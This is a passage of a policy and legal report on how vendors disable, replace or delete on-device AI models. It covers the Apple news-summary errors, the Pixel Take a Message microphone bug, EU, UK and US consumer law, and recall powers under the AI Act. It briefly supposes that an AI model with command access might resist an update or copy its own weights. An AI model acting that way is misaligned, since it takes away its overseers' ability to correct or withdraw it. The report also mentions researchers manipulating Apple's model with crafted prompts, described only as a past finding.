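Apple's notification summaries are the best test so far, because the feature was already on people's phones when it failed. The feature condenses several notifications from one app into a short overview. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that its model runs locally. That fits *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, which lists summarisation among the tasks of Apple's on-device model.

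On 21 November 2024 the feature condensed three alerts from the New York Times app into one, which began "Netanyahu arrested". The Israeli prime minister had not been arrested; the article was about an International Criminal Court warrant for his arrest. A journalist at the investigative news site ProPublica posted a screenshot. In December, the week Apple launched these features in Britain, a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly.

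The errors continued on 3 January, when the feature generated alerts that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Three days later, in its first formal response, Apple promised a software update that would make it clearer when a summary came from AI, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, replied that a label would leave readers to work out for themselves whether the news was true. Ten days after its first response, Apple suspended the summaries for news.

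| Date | Event | Days since the first known error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | False summary of New York Times alerts | 0 |
| By 14 December | The BBC complains | 23 or fewer |
| 6 January 2025 | Apple promises clearer labels | 46 |
| 16 January | Apple announces the suspension, starting with test versions | 56 |
| 27 January | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to everyone | 67 |
| 22 July | The summaries return in a test version of iOS 26 | 243 |

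A programmer's blog post about the error (Willison, 2024) gives the latest possible date for the complaint, and Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) gives the date of the suspension.

Apple disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment apps through a system update, iOS 18.3. Its release notes, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025), describe these summaries as "temporarily unavailable". The notes list no change to older versions, so a phone still on iOS 18.2 presumably kept summarising headlines. If Apple followed the schedule Federighi described in 2022, some phones would not have installed the update automatically until late February.

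In iOS 18.3, Apple disabled summaries for news and entertainment apps but did not remove the model. Phones still summarised messages and other alerts, now in italics. 9to5Mac found that news apps stayed switched on for summaries in the settings menu, with a note that summaries were unavailable. The disablement was narrow, and Apple could reverse it without asking users to set anything up again, but it was broader than the complaint. The 9to5Mac writer could see why Apple had stopped summarising news but not why it had included entertainment apps. Apple may have had only one switch for both categories.

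The summaries came back about six months later. Users could choose them by category, and each summary of a news alert carried a label, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). AppleInsider reported a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning. Apple told users it had improved the feature, and iOS 26 may have included better model weights as well as better labels. But heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that some of the new summaries were still strange. Reporters Without Borders had wanted Apple to wait until there was no risk of a false headline, a condition that probably no language model can meet.

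### Take a Message on older Pixels

Take a Message answers calls that a Pixel phone's owner has missed or declined. It asks the caller to leave a message, transcribes it and checks it for spam. The feature "runs entirely on device", according to Google's *Take a Message combines the best of Call Screen and Call Notes*.

For a few people, it also turned on the phone's microphone and sent the sound to the caller. Callers could overhear what people said about them after declining their calls. The only sign was the small green dot that Android shows when the microphone is in use.

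A Pixel 5 owner reported this fault on Reddit in September 2025, and owners of a Pixel 10 and a Pixel 4a described it too in November. By the time 9to5Google's *Rare bug with Pixel Phone app ‘Take a Message’* collected the accounts in January, there were at least six. One Pixel 4a owner had triggered the fault twice on purpose, but 9to5Google's staff couldn't reproduce it on three of their own phones. Android Authority's *Weird bug on Pixel's Phone app might be leaking your audio* (2026) covered the fault on 22 January.

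Google acted on 28 January, according to Android Central's *Google disables Take a Message on older Pixel phones*. That was six days after the Android Authority article and 120 to 149 days after the first report, depending on when in September the Reddit post appeared. Google disabled the feature on the Pixel 4 and 5 series, along with a newer version of its call screening. These phones no longer get Android updates, as Abner Li pointed out in *Google confirms ‘Take a Message’ microphone bug, disabling on old Pixel phones*.

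Google could still turn off Take a Message on phones it had stopped supporting, so it must have had some channel other than a system update, though it did not name one. The feature belongs to the Phone app, so Google could have sent a new version of the app or changed a remote setting. Either would need an internet connection, but Take a Message works without one. A Pixel 5 with Wi-Fi and mobile data turned off could therefore have kept answering calls, and perhaps transmitting sound, after Google had disabled the feature elsewhere.

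Google did not report deleting any model weights. The fault was probably in how the phone handled sound during a call, not in a model, so deleting weights would not have fixed it.

Google may not have disabled Take a Message on every affected phone. It confirmed the problem only on the Pixel 4 and 5, and left the feature on for newer models, including the Pixel 10. If the Pixel 10 owner who reported a problem in November had the same fault, Google missed at least one affected model. Android Authority's *Google disables Take a Message on some Pixel phones* noted that the company did not say how many devices were affected or when the feature would return.

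Take a Message does not seem to have returned to the older phones. By March 2026, Google's *Handle your missed or declined calls with Take a Message feature* listed it for the Pixel 6 and higher. Another help page, *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private*, still listed all Pixels with Android 11 or later in April, but Google may have forgotten to update it. A repair may have needed an Android update that the older phones can't get. If so, the end of support prevented Google from restoring the feature, though not from withdrawing it.

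### Daily Hub and Dictation

Daily Hub was a digest of the weather, appointments and suggested reading that Google introduced with the Pixel 10 in August 2025. It worked badly and often failed to appear, according to Android Central's *Pixel 10's Daily Hub is gone for now*. Google paused it less than two weeks after the phones went on sale, as Tech Edition's *Google pauses Pixel 10 Daily Hub to improve performance* (2025) reported. Google called it a public preview and promised an improved version. Some of its content came from Google's online services, and it isn't clear how much of the AI ran on the phone.

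Google made no announcement until 9to5Google noticed that the feature was missing. Droid Life's reviewers had several Pixel 10s and hadn't noticed. If professional reviewers can miss the removal of an advertised feature, vendors may well have withdrawn less visible ones without anyone reporting it. The public cases are probably biased towards faults that made good headlines.

The Dictation fault was much better known. On 25 February 2025, iPhone users found that when they dictated the word "racist", the phone briefly displayed "Trump" before correcting itself. A video of this spread on TikTok. The next day Apple blamed the speech recognition model and said it was already sending out a fix, according to OPB's *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch that suggests replacing the word 'racist'* (2025).

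If that model was on the phone, Apple replaced or corrected it within a day or so, which would be the closest thing to an emergency replacement on record. But The Star's *Apple’s dictation system transcribes the word ‘racist’ as ‘Trump’* (2025), a New York Times report, quotes John Burkey, an outside AI developer, who thought the problem had begun with an update to Apple's servers. A company can usually fix a server fault on the server, so the case is better evidence of how fast Apple moves when it doesn't have to wait for people to update their phones.

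### Faults in the model itself

In the news and voicemail cases, stopping one feature was enough to stop the harm. A fault in the weights is harder to contain because it can affect every app that uses the model.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes faults of this kind in Apple's model. The organisation, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, had the model summarise 200 invented news stories about people of different ethnic groups. The summaries mentioned ethnicity in 53% of cases when the main character was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In a test with 70,000 descriptions of people at work, each containing an ambiguous pronoun, the model assigned the pronoun to a particular profession 77% of the time. Two thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes.

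AI Forensics reached the model through the programming tools that Apple gives app developers. Other companies' apps could therefore produce similar summaries, even if Apple stopped summarising notifications. Apple could try to filter the output, but a filter would probably miss a bias that shows up only across hundreds of summaries, so a proper repair would require new weights.

Apple may have replaced a model partly for safety reasons without saying so. According to Fox News, researchers at RSAC told the company in October 2025 that they could manipulate its on-device model with specially written prompts, and Apple hardened its protections in version 26.4 of its systems. That release also included a new version of the model, but the two changes may be unrelated.

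Vendors replace models in routine updates, and some of those updates presumably correct faults. Nobody outside the companies has seen a case where a vendor quickly replaced a model because it was harmful, with figures for how many copies the replacement reached. Mass deletion is even less tested. The nearest example may be the developer who lost Gemini Nano from Chrome in May 2026, and if Google caused that, it was by accident.

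### How the cases compare

| Case | Where the AI ran | From first complaint to action | What the vendor did | Devices it missed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | On the device | 24 days at most | Changed the release plan | None in general use | Yes, off until the user turns it on |
| News summaries | On the device | 56 days to the announcement, 67 to the update | Blocked one category of apps through a system update | Presumably those without iOS 18.3 | Yes, with labels and a warning |
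| Take a Message | On the device | 120 to 149 days | Disabled the feature on two series of phones, by an undisclosed channel | Newer Pixels, if they had the fault | Apparently not |
| Daily Hub | Unclear | Less than two weeks after the phones went on sale | Paused the preview, by an undisclosed channel | Unknown | Promised |
| Dictation | Possibly a server | 1 day | Sent out a fix | Unknown | Not withdrawn |

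Outsiders drew attention to the problem in nearly all of these cases. That may be hard to avoid with on-device AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can examine the answers, subject to its privacy rules, but Apple didn't receive the summaries that people's phones produced. Apple relied on users to report bad summaries through a button, and has not disclosed how many did.

Apple and Google were willing to switch off these features, but users could easily do without them. One-line news summaries are not essential, and a Pixel owner without Take a Message still has ordinary voicemail. That made it easier for both companies to be cautious, and they switched off somewhat more than people had complained about. They might hesitate longer over a model that detects scams, or one that thousands of other companies' apps depend on. Even with the news summaries, Apple tried adding a label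 before switching them off.

Most of the delay came before vendors decided to act. Apple announced the suspension 56 days after the first false headline, and iOS 18.3 followed 11 days later. A remote setting could have saved those 11 days, plus the time owners took to install the update, but the summaries would still have run for eight weeks. With Take a Message, at least 114 days of the delay had passed before Android Authority wrote about it. CrowdStrike pulled its faulty file much faster, but that file was crashing computers, so the company didn't need to be persuaded that there was a problem.

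There is almost no evidence on whether the vendors' orders reached all the intended devices. None of the vendors published even the number of devices its order had reached, although Microsoft had published that number for its 2020 rollback of a Windows fault.

### If someone resists

These were also easy cases, because hardly anyone wanted the faulty behaviour to continue. In an emergency, more people might want it to, and the record so far would then be a poor guide.

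The vendor might resist withdrawing a model. Apple did not formally answer the BBC's complaint for at least 23 days, when only an optional feature and some bad publicity were at stake. A vendor would have more reason to dispute the fault or offer a smaller change if it had to disable a model it was advertising as the main reason to buy its phones. None of the cases involved a government order, so they don't establish how a vendor would respond to one.

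Users had no reason to keep a false headline or a microphone that turned itself on, so these cases don't show how many people would try to keep a model they valued. The share of phones that weren't updated to iOS 18.3 wouldn't show this either, even if Apple published it, because most of their owners were probably just slow to update.

None of these models could have resisted. The notification summariser, for example, only took in text and produced text, so it had no means of blocking an update or moving its own weights. A model that could run commands on the computer might resist if it had enough permissions and some tendency to use them that way, but the cases contain no example of this.

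Vendors could supply some of the missing evidence without waiting for an emergency. For example, Google could ask for volunteers, remotely delete Gemini Nano from their computers, and publish the share of those computers that no longer had it after a day and after a month. This would test the deletion code and the channel that delivers the order on real machines. The results would still overstate how many computers a contested withdrawal would reach, because people who intended to keep the model wouldn't volunteer.

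## When consumer law limits removing an AI function

Apple switched off news summaries and Google switched off Take a Message, and neither is known to have compensated anyone. Consumer law determines whether a company could do the same with a feature that people bought a phone to get, but most of that law predates phones with language models.

The European Union has the most specific rules, in two directives that each member country has written into its own law. *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers apps, downloads and online services. *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Sale of Goods Directive, covers physical products and the software that belongs to them. Both protect people who buy for private use, so a company that lost an AI function on its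 work laptops would have to rely on its contract.

Both directives require a product to be "in conformity", which means it must match the contract and have the features a buyer could reasonably expect, given what the seller and manufacturer advertised.

### Removing a function from a subscription

Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive applies when a business supplies digital content over a period of time, as with a subscription. It lets the business make changes that aren't needed to keep the product in conformity, on these conditions:

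| Condition | Example: removing an AI summariser from an app |
|---|---|
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it | The terms mention faults in the AI model as a reason for removing features |
| The change costs the customer nothing extra | The business can't move the summariser to a more expensive plan |
| The business explains the change clearly | The customer gets a plain message that the summariser is going |
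| If the change does more than minor harm, the business gives notice reasonably in advance, in a form the customer can keep | An email gives the date and explains the customer's right to leave |

According to the directive's preamble, valid reasons can include adapting to new technology, coping with more users, or another important operational need. A serious fault in a model would presumably qualify, but the contract must already provide for it.

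Whether the harm is minor depends on the product's nature and on what is normal for products of the same type, not on how much one customer liked the feature. Losing a summariser would probably be minor in a weather app but not in an app for transcribing meetings.

If the harm is more than minor, the customer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. Suppose someone pays €120 for a year, and the business lawfully removes the summariser after four months. If the customer leaves a month later, the business has 14 days to refund the €70 paid for the remaining seven months. If the business ignored the conditions and the removal put the app out of conformity, it would also owe €10 for the month the customer spent without the summariser.

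The customer loses this right to leave if the business lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version stays in conformity. This exception works well for a redesign that some customers dislike. It is little use to a vendor withdrawing a model because it is dangerous, since the vendor would have to leave that model in place.

Article 19 doesn't cover an app that someone buys outright. If the developer later deleted the app's model, the buyer would have to argue that the developer had failed to keep the app in conformity, or had broken the contract under national law.

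### Changes made for safety

Conformity includes security, and the directive requires businesses to supply the security updates a product needs to stay in conformity. If scammers learned to fool a model and the vendor replaced it with an equally capable one, the vendor would be fulfilling this duty. It would have to tell customers about the update, but it wouldn't need to meet the conditions in Article 19.

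Disabling or deleting the model without replacing it is harder to classify, because it fixes a security defect by removing a function. Article 19 has no exception for emergencies. A vendor that removed a function overnight could argue that an hour's notice was reasonable in the circumstances, or that the removal was the first step of a repair. Even if a court accepted either argument, a paying customer could still ask the vendor to restore the function within a reasonable time, and could claim a price reduction or end the contract if it didn't.

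The business liable to consumers may not be the one that withdrew the model. Suppose a developer sells a subscription to an Android app that relies on Gemini Nano, and Google withdraws Nano. The customers' contract is with the developer, so they would claim against the developer. The directive lets national law decide whom the developer could then pursue. According to the preamble, the developer's right to recover its losses shouldn't extend to software supplied free under an open-source licence, so a developer who had built the app on a free open-source model would probably bear the loss alone.

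### A model that comes with a phone

The Sale of Goods Directive requires sellers to provide updates, but it has no equivalent to Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, so it sets no conditions under which a seller may remove a function.

The directive covers software that comes with a product under the sales contract if the product couldn't perform its functions without it. The preamble to the Digital Content Directive treats a video app as part of the sale if a smart TV was advertised as including it. A phone advertised for its AI features is a close parallel. The Council of the EU (2018) acknowledged, while governments were negotiating the text, that this approach left room for interpretation. A seller might argue that an AI summariser isn't covered because a phone can make calls without it. In cases of doubt, the directive presumes that the software is part of the sale.

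The seller could also argue that the AI function worked when it delivered the phone, and that a seller is mainly liable for defects that existed at delivery. The buyer could reply that the contract provided for a continuous supply of the function, which makes the seller liable for problems that arise during at least the first two years after delivery. Alternatively, the buyer could argue that removing an advertised function through an update breaches the duty to keep the phone in conformity.

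A court might interpret the missing clause to mean that a seller needs permission to remove a feature, or that the directive doesn't regulate such changes and ordinary contract law applies. The first reading seems more natural, because it would be odd if a person who paid €900 for a phone had less protection than one who paid €5 a month for an app. No court seems to have decided the point for an AI function.

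A buyer who won would first be entitled to a repair or a replacement. A replacement phone would be pointless if it lost the same function as soon as it went online, so the realistic remedies are restoring the function or reducing the price. The reduction is proportionate to the lost value, so if the phone is worth 5% less without the function, a buyer who paid €900 could claim €45. The buyer could return the phone for a refund only if the defect was more than minor, and the seller would have to prove that it was minor.

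The claim is against the seller, which may be a shop or mobile network that had nothing to do with the withdrawal and can't reverse it. Apple would face claims over its own decision only from people who bought their phones from Apple.

### The same model supplied in three ways

Suppose a vendor deletes the same AI model from three people's phones on the same day. Ana's phone came with the model, and the phone's advertisements featured it. Ben bought his phone a year before the model existed and got the model in a free update. Clara pays €10 a month for an app that installs the model.

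Ana can complain to the shop, subject to the uncertainties just described. Clara can cancel and recover anything she has paid in advance. Ben is in the weakest position, because nobody promised him the model when he bought the phone, which conforms to the contract without it. He might have rights under the Digital Content Directive if he provided personal data that the vendor used for something besides supplying the feature. But an on-device model may send the vendor no personal data, and technical information about the phone normally isn't enough for the directive to apply. Even if it did apply, Ben would get no refund, because he paid no money for the model.

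Ben's position would be stronger if the vendor had advertised the feature before he bought the phone. Apple advertised Apple Intelligence when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, although the first features arrived only in October. Buyers could reasonably treat those features as part of the sale. But owners of the Pixel 4 and 5 got Take a Message years after buying their phones, so they probably had no claim when Google turned it off.

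Like Ben, most Chrome users pay nothing for the browser, but those who sign in to a Google account may provide enough personal data for the directive to apply. If it does, they can end the contract even over a minor defect, though in practice this would mean little more than uninstalling Chrome.

### Terms that reserve the right to change anything

Software licences often let the vendor change or remove features at any time. In the EU, such a term might not bind a consumer. The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 invalidates standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those allowing a business to alter a product's characteristics without a valid reason. A term that allows removal "for any reason" would also fail the first condition of Article 19.

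A vendor could protect itself better by being specific at the time of sale. Under both directives, a product isn't defective if the business told the buyer that a particular characteristic fell short of the normal standard and the buyer expressly and separately accepted this. A separate tick box stating that AI summaries will work only until 2028 might be enough, but a sentence deep in the licence would not be.

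What counts as a modification is less clear. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal article on the Digital Content Directive, treats the word's meaning as one of the questions to be settled. If a replacement model refused so many more requests that a paying customer could do much less with the product, the customer would have a good argument that the vendor had modified it.

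### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU without adopting either directive and relies on the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If the contract lets a business modify digital content, section 40 requires the modified version to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The business may improve features or add new ones, as long as the content still matches its description. Removing an advertised function would usually breach this rule.

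The Act has no equivalent of the 30-day right to leave. The customer can ask for a repair and, if that fails, for a price reduction of up to the full amount. If the digital content in a phone, such as a built-in model, fails to conform, so does the phone.

Section 40 also treats the claim as arising when the business first supplied the content, even if the business changed it years later. In England, people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, so someone who loses a function in the seventh year might already be too late to sue.

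Free content gets less protection. The Act covers it if it came with something the customer paid for and isn't generally available without payment, which could include a model that comes only with certain phones. If a vendor's careless update damages the customer's device or other files, the Act can require repair or compensation even if the content was free. This could apply if a mistaken order to delete a model also erased the owner's documents.

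### The United States

The United States has no federal law like Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a vendor under the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but individuals can't sue under it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

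The FTC has considered remote disablement under the unfairness test. In 2016 Nest shut down the service behind its Revolv hubs, which controlled lights and locks, and the hubs stopped working. FTC staff investigated whether this had unjustifiably harmed the owners. They closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. An AI vendor could reasonably infer that offering refunds reduces its legal risk, though the decision didn't establish a rule.

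Individuals have to rely on state consumer law, their contracts and, sometimes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This federal anti-hacking law covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation by sending it a command, and it defines damage to include making data or a program unavailable. A vendor that deletes a model from someone's laptop makes a program's data unavailable, so the dispute would be about authorisation. The vendor would argue that its terms of use provided it.

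Two older disputes are the best guides to how such cases might go.

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature called "Other OS", which let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. On 1 April 2010 Sony released an update that removed the feature, citing security. A hacker had used it a few months earlier to get around the console's protections. Owners who refused the update lost online play and could not run new games that required it.

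Owners brought a class action against Sony in California. The trial judge accepted that their frustration was understandable but dismissed the case in 2011. The claim under the hacking law failed largely because owners had chosen to install the update. In 2014 an appeals court revived some claims under California's consumer laws. Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million, and owners could apply for up to $65 each. After eight years, no court had ruled on whether a company may remove an advertised function for security reasons.

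A British buyer who complained to Amazon, the console's seller, in 2010 got a result much faster. The buyer cited European sales law, and Amazon refunded £84, about a fifth of the price. The refund shows how a claim against the seller can work even when the manufacturer made the change, although one shop's decision to settle a complaint isn't a precedent.

The other dispute began in July 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had uploaded those editions didn't have the rights to sell them. Amazon refunded the price, but a Michigan student named Justin Gawronski lost the use of the notes he had made on *1984* for school. He sued, partly under the hacking law, and Amazon settled within about two months for $150,000.

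Amazon also promised not to delete books remotely from American customers' Kindles unless the customer agreed, the customer got a refund or failed to pay, a court or regulator ordered it, or deletion was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network. The agreement bound only Amazon, but an AI vendor could adopt similar exceptions in its own policy for deleting models.

Silently deleting an AI model would resemble the Kindle case more than Sony's, because Kindle owners didn't get even the poor choice that PlayStation owners had. Amazon settled early, so no court decided whether its terms authorised the deletion. As with the student's notes, a refund for a deleted model wouldn't cover a prompt library or an adapter that someone had spent weeks making for it.

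### The lawsuits over Apple Intelligence

Some American buyers have sued over missing AI functions. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could draw on a person's messages and emails, and it later advertised this version with the iPhone 16. Apple announced a delay in March 2025, and buyers sued that month in federal court in California, arguing that they had paid for features that didn't exist. No court seems to have decided their claims on the merits.

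These cases are about false advertising, so they are only indirectly relevant to removing a function. Buyers can argue that an advertisement was misleading from the start if the company hadn't built the function it advertised. But if the function works for two years and the company then withdraws it because of an unexpected fault, the original advertisement may have been accurate. Buyers would then have to show that the company had promised, or led them to expect, that the function would last.

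### Installing a model without asking

The dispute over Chrome's 4 GB file instead concerns whether Google was allowed to put the model on people's computers at all. Hanff's original post on That Privacy Guy relies mainly on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU rule behind cookie banners. That rule requires informed consent for "the storing of information, or the gaining of access to information already stored" on a user's device, as quoted in Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice*.

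Hanff argues that model weights are information, that Chrome stores them on the user's device, and that nobody consented. The rule has an exception for storage that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff says this exception doesn't apply, because Chrome works without the model and the user hasn't asked for anything that requires it.

The first part of this argument is strong. The EU's highest court held in Planet49 (2019) that the rule covers any information, personal or not. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also reads the rule broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the board's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" as very wide, and notes that the final guidelines of October 2024 changed little.

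The exception is more open to argument. Chrome's ordinary updates also store files without a separate request, and few people would want a consent box for each security fix. Google could argue that someone who installs a browser has requested its protection against scams, and that the model is part of that protection. But this argument is harder to make for Chrome's other AI functions, and it would be weaker if a computer received the model before its owner had used any of them.

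Google hasn't made this argument in detail in public. In a statement to Engadget, it emphasised that the model helps detect scams and that users can remove it through a setting. Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, also defended the model as important for security (Shah, 2026, *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash*). Hanff replied in a later post on That Privacy Guy that the law requires people to opt in, so letting them opt out isn't enough. Hanff is right about the general rule, so Google's reply matters only if the exception applies.

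DigiconAsia reported that Google also relied on its terms of service. This is probably its weakest defence, since the court in Planet49 held that even a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

### What regulators have done

No regulator seems to have announced action against Google over the model. DigiconAsia found no formal proceedings when it covered the dispute. As of late November 2026, the summaries of Hanff's posts listed with That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* mentioned none either.

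A related complaint shows one reason enforcement may be slow. In April 2026 Hanff complained to Malta's data protection regulator that Anthropic's desktop app had written small configuration files into several browsers' folders without consent. The regulator transferred the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European company. But it declined to investigate the ePrivacy part itself because its powers under that law covered only companies established in Malta, according to correspondence published by That Privacy Guy. One country's regulator can lead a case for the whole EU under general data protection law, but not under the ePrivacy Directive. The Maltese regulator told Hanff to take the ePrivacy part to Ireland directly. Hanff expects the Irish regulator to refuse it too, because the device is in Malta.

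A complaint about Chrome could face the same obstacle in Malta, but not in every country. Regulators can generally act if the company has an establishment in their country that is involved in the activity. The French regulator fined Google €325 million in September 2025, partly for placing cookies without valid consent, so it is able and willing to apply the rule to Google.

The rule may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments to privacy law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that their text would remove the need for consent in some cases, such as certain measurements of advertising. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the text could change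 in the negotiations that follow.

### Whether the same rule covers a remote deletion

Article 5(3) applies to a withdrawal only if the vendor stores information on the device or gains access to information already there. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, quoted in *Comments to the Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope*, either is enough.

Replacing a model involves storage because the device saves a new file, and disabling one usually does too because the device saves a new setting. Deletion stores nothing, and it isn't obvious that erasing a file counts as accessing it. But to confirm a deletion, the vendor needs the device to report whether the file is still there, which looks much more like access to stored information. A vendor might therefore need a stronger legal justification for checking a deletion than for carrying it out.

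Consent to the original download could cover later updates and checks if the vendor had explained them. A security fix for a feature someone is using may also count as strictly necessary. The hardest case is a model the user never agreed to have, but a vendor that deleted it would probably face few complaints. Hanff himself wrote that if Google silently removed the unrequested copies and asked before installing any more, this would show that the company "can read the room".

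### Notice, refunds and untested cases

For the EU, the likely position on the main kinds of withdrawal is as follows.

| Withdrawal | Is it lawful? | Would the customer get money back? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a faulty model with an equally capable one | Yes, with notice, and the law may require it | No |
| Removing a function from a subscription | Yes, with advance notice and a valid reason in the contract | The unused part of the fee, if the loss is more than minor and the customer leaves |
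| Removing an advertised function from a phone | Untested | Probably a price reduction if the function isn't restored, or a full refund if the loss is serious |
| Removing a function that arrived later in a free update | Probably | Usually not |
| Deleting a paid function in an emergency, without notice | Untested | Probably, if the vendor doesn't restore the function in a reasonable time |

British law would probably have similar results for an advertised function, but without the special right to leave a subscription. In the United States, the outcome would depend more on the contract and the advertising, and a vendor that offered refunds would face much less legal risk.

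Courts may not hear the untested cases for some time, because few people would sue over €45. Consumer organisations are more likely to sue, and EU law allows them to do so on behalf of large groups. If a million buyers were each entitled to €45, the sellers would owe €45 million, which could make a company hesitate to withdraw a popular function as a precaution.

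## When the law requires a model to be withdrawn

Product law can require a vendor to remove a function even if customers want to keep it, whereas consumer law mostly limits when a vendor may remove one. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI according to the risks it poses.

### Withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

In the Act, "withdrawal" means only stopping further supply. The European Commission's *Article 3* uses a different word, "recall", for returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A vendor could therefore withdraw a model in the EU sense by removing it from its download server, while every installed copy kept working.

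| What the vendor does | Closest term in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Stops offering the download | Withdrawal |
| Replaces the model with a corrected one | Corrective action to bring the system into conformity |
| Disables the model | Recall |
| Deletes the model | Recall, as a way of taking the system out of service |

"Return" suits a toaster better than a file, because sending a file back leaves a copy behind.

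The definition of recall refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition would let a vendor recall a summariser from a dentist's work phone but not from the same dentist's private phone. This may matter less than it seems, since the duty to correct a faulty system has no such limit.

Both definitions also concern AI systems, not models. Gemini Nano is a model, and the Recorder app that uses it is a system, so an order to recall Recorder's summaries might leave Gemini Nano's weights on the device.

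### Who has to act

The provider (the company that offers a system under its own name) sometimes has to act without waiting for an order. Under *Article 20* of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". High-risk systems are mostly those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

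Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, must evaluate any AI system it suspects of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU, which would include one on a user's private phone. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

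For many on-device features, though, the responsible regulator may be the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, puts the AI Office in sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Google's own features built on Gemini Nano seem to fit. But the regulation makes an exception for systems "related to" products under the laws in Annex I. Those laws include the rules on radio equipment, which cover phones. It is unclear whether a summariser that comes with a phone is "related to" it. Chrome on a PC fits the AI Office's remit better, because people usually install it separately.

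The AI Office can order a recall, but the process can be slow. If a national authority asks it to step in, it has up to four months to decide. It must also send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. After ordering corrective action, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €365 billion a year, that is up to €50 million a day.

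*Article 93* of the AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, whatever systems the model is in. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define the recall of a model, but recall would naturally mean disabling or deleting the weights for every app that uses them.

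### The dates now in force

The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Orders by national authorities (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
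| Requests about general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Providers' own duty to act (Article 20), Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers' own duty to act (Article 20), Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities can therefore already order a recall, but the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Until they do, recall orders will mostly concern practices the Act bans outright and breaches of its transparency rules, such as failing to mark AI-generated images.

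The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. If a developer is selling a recruitment app with its own on-device model in November 2027, Article 20 won't apply to the app while its design stays the same. New weights might count as a significant change, which would give the developer a reason to keep a mediocre model rather than replace it.

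### Whether an ordinary assistant falls under these rules

A phone assistant that summarises messages and corrects grammar is almost certainly not high-risk. Under the amended Act, a system used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Outside assessments that a product needs only because of risks such as radio interference don't count towards high-risk status, so a phone's radio doesn't make its assistant high-risk. Scam detection is a closer case because a safety component can protect property as well as people, but it would be high-risk only if the phone also needed an outside assessment on health or safety grounds.

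A model can become part of a high-risk system if someone else uses it for a sensitive purpose. If a developer builds an app that uses Gemini Nano to rank job applicants, the developer is the provider of that system. If the app turned out to be biased, the developer would have to disable or recall it, but Google would not have to withdraw Nano from everyone's phone.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models is more likely to apply. Its 2025 guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

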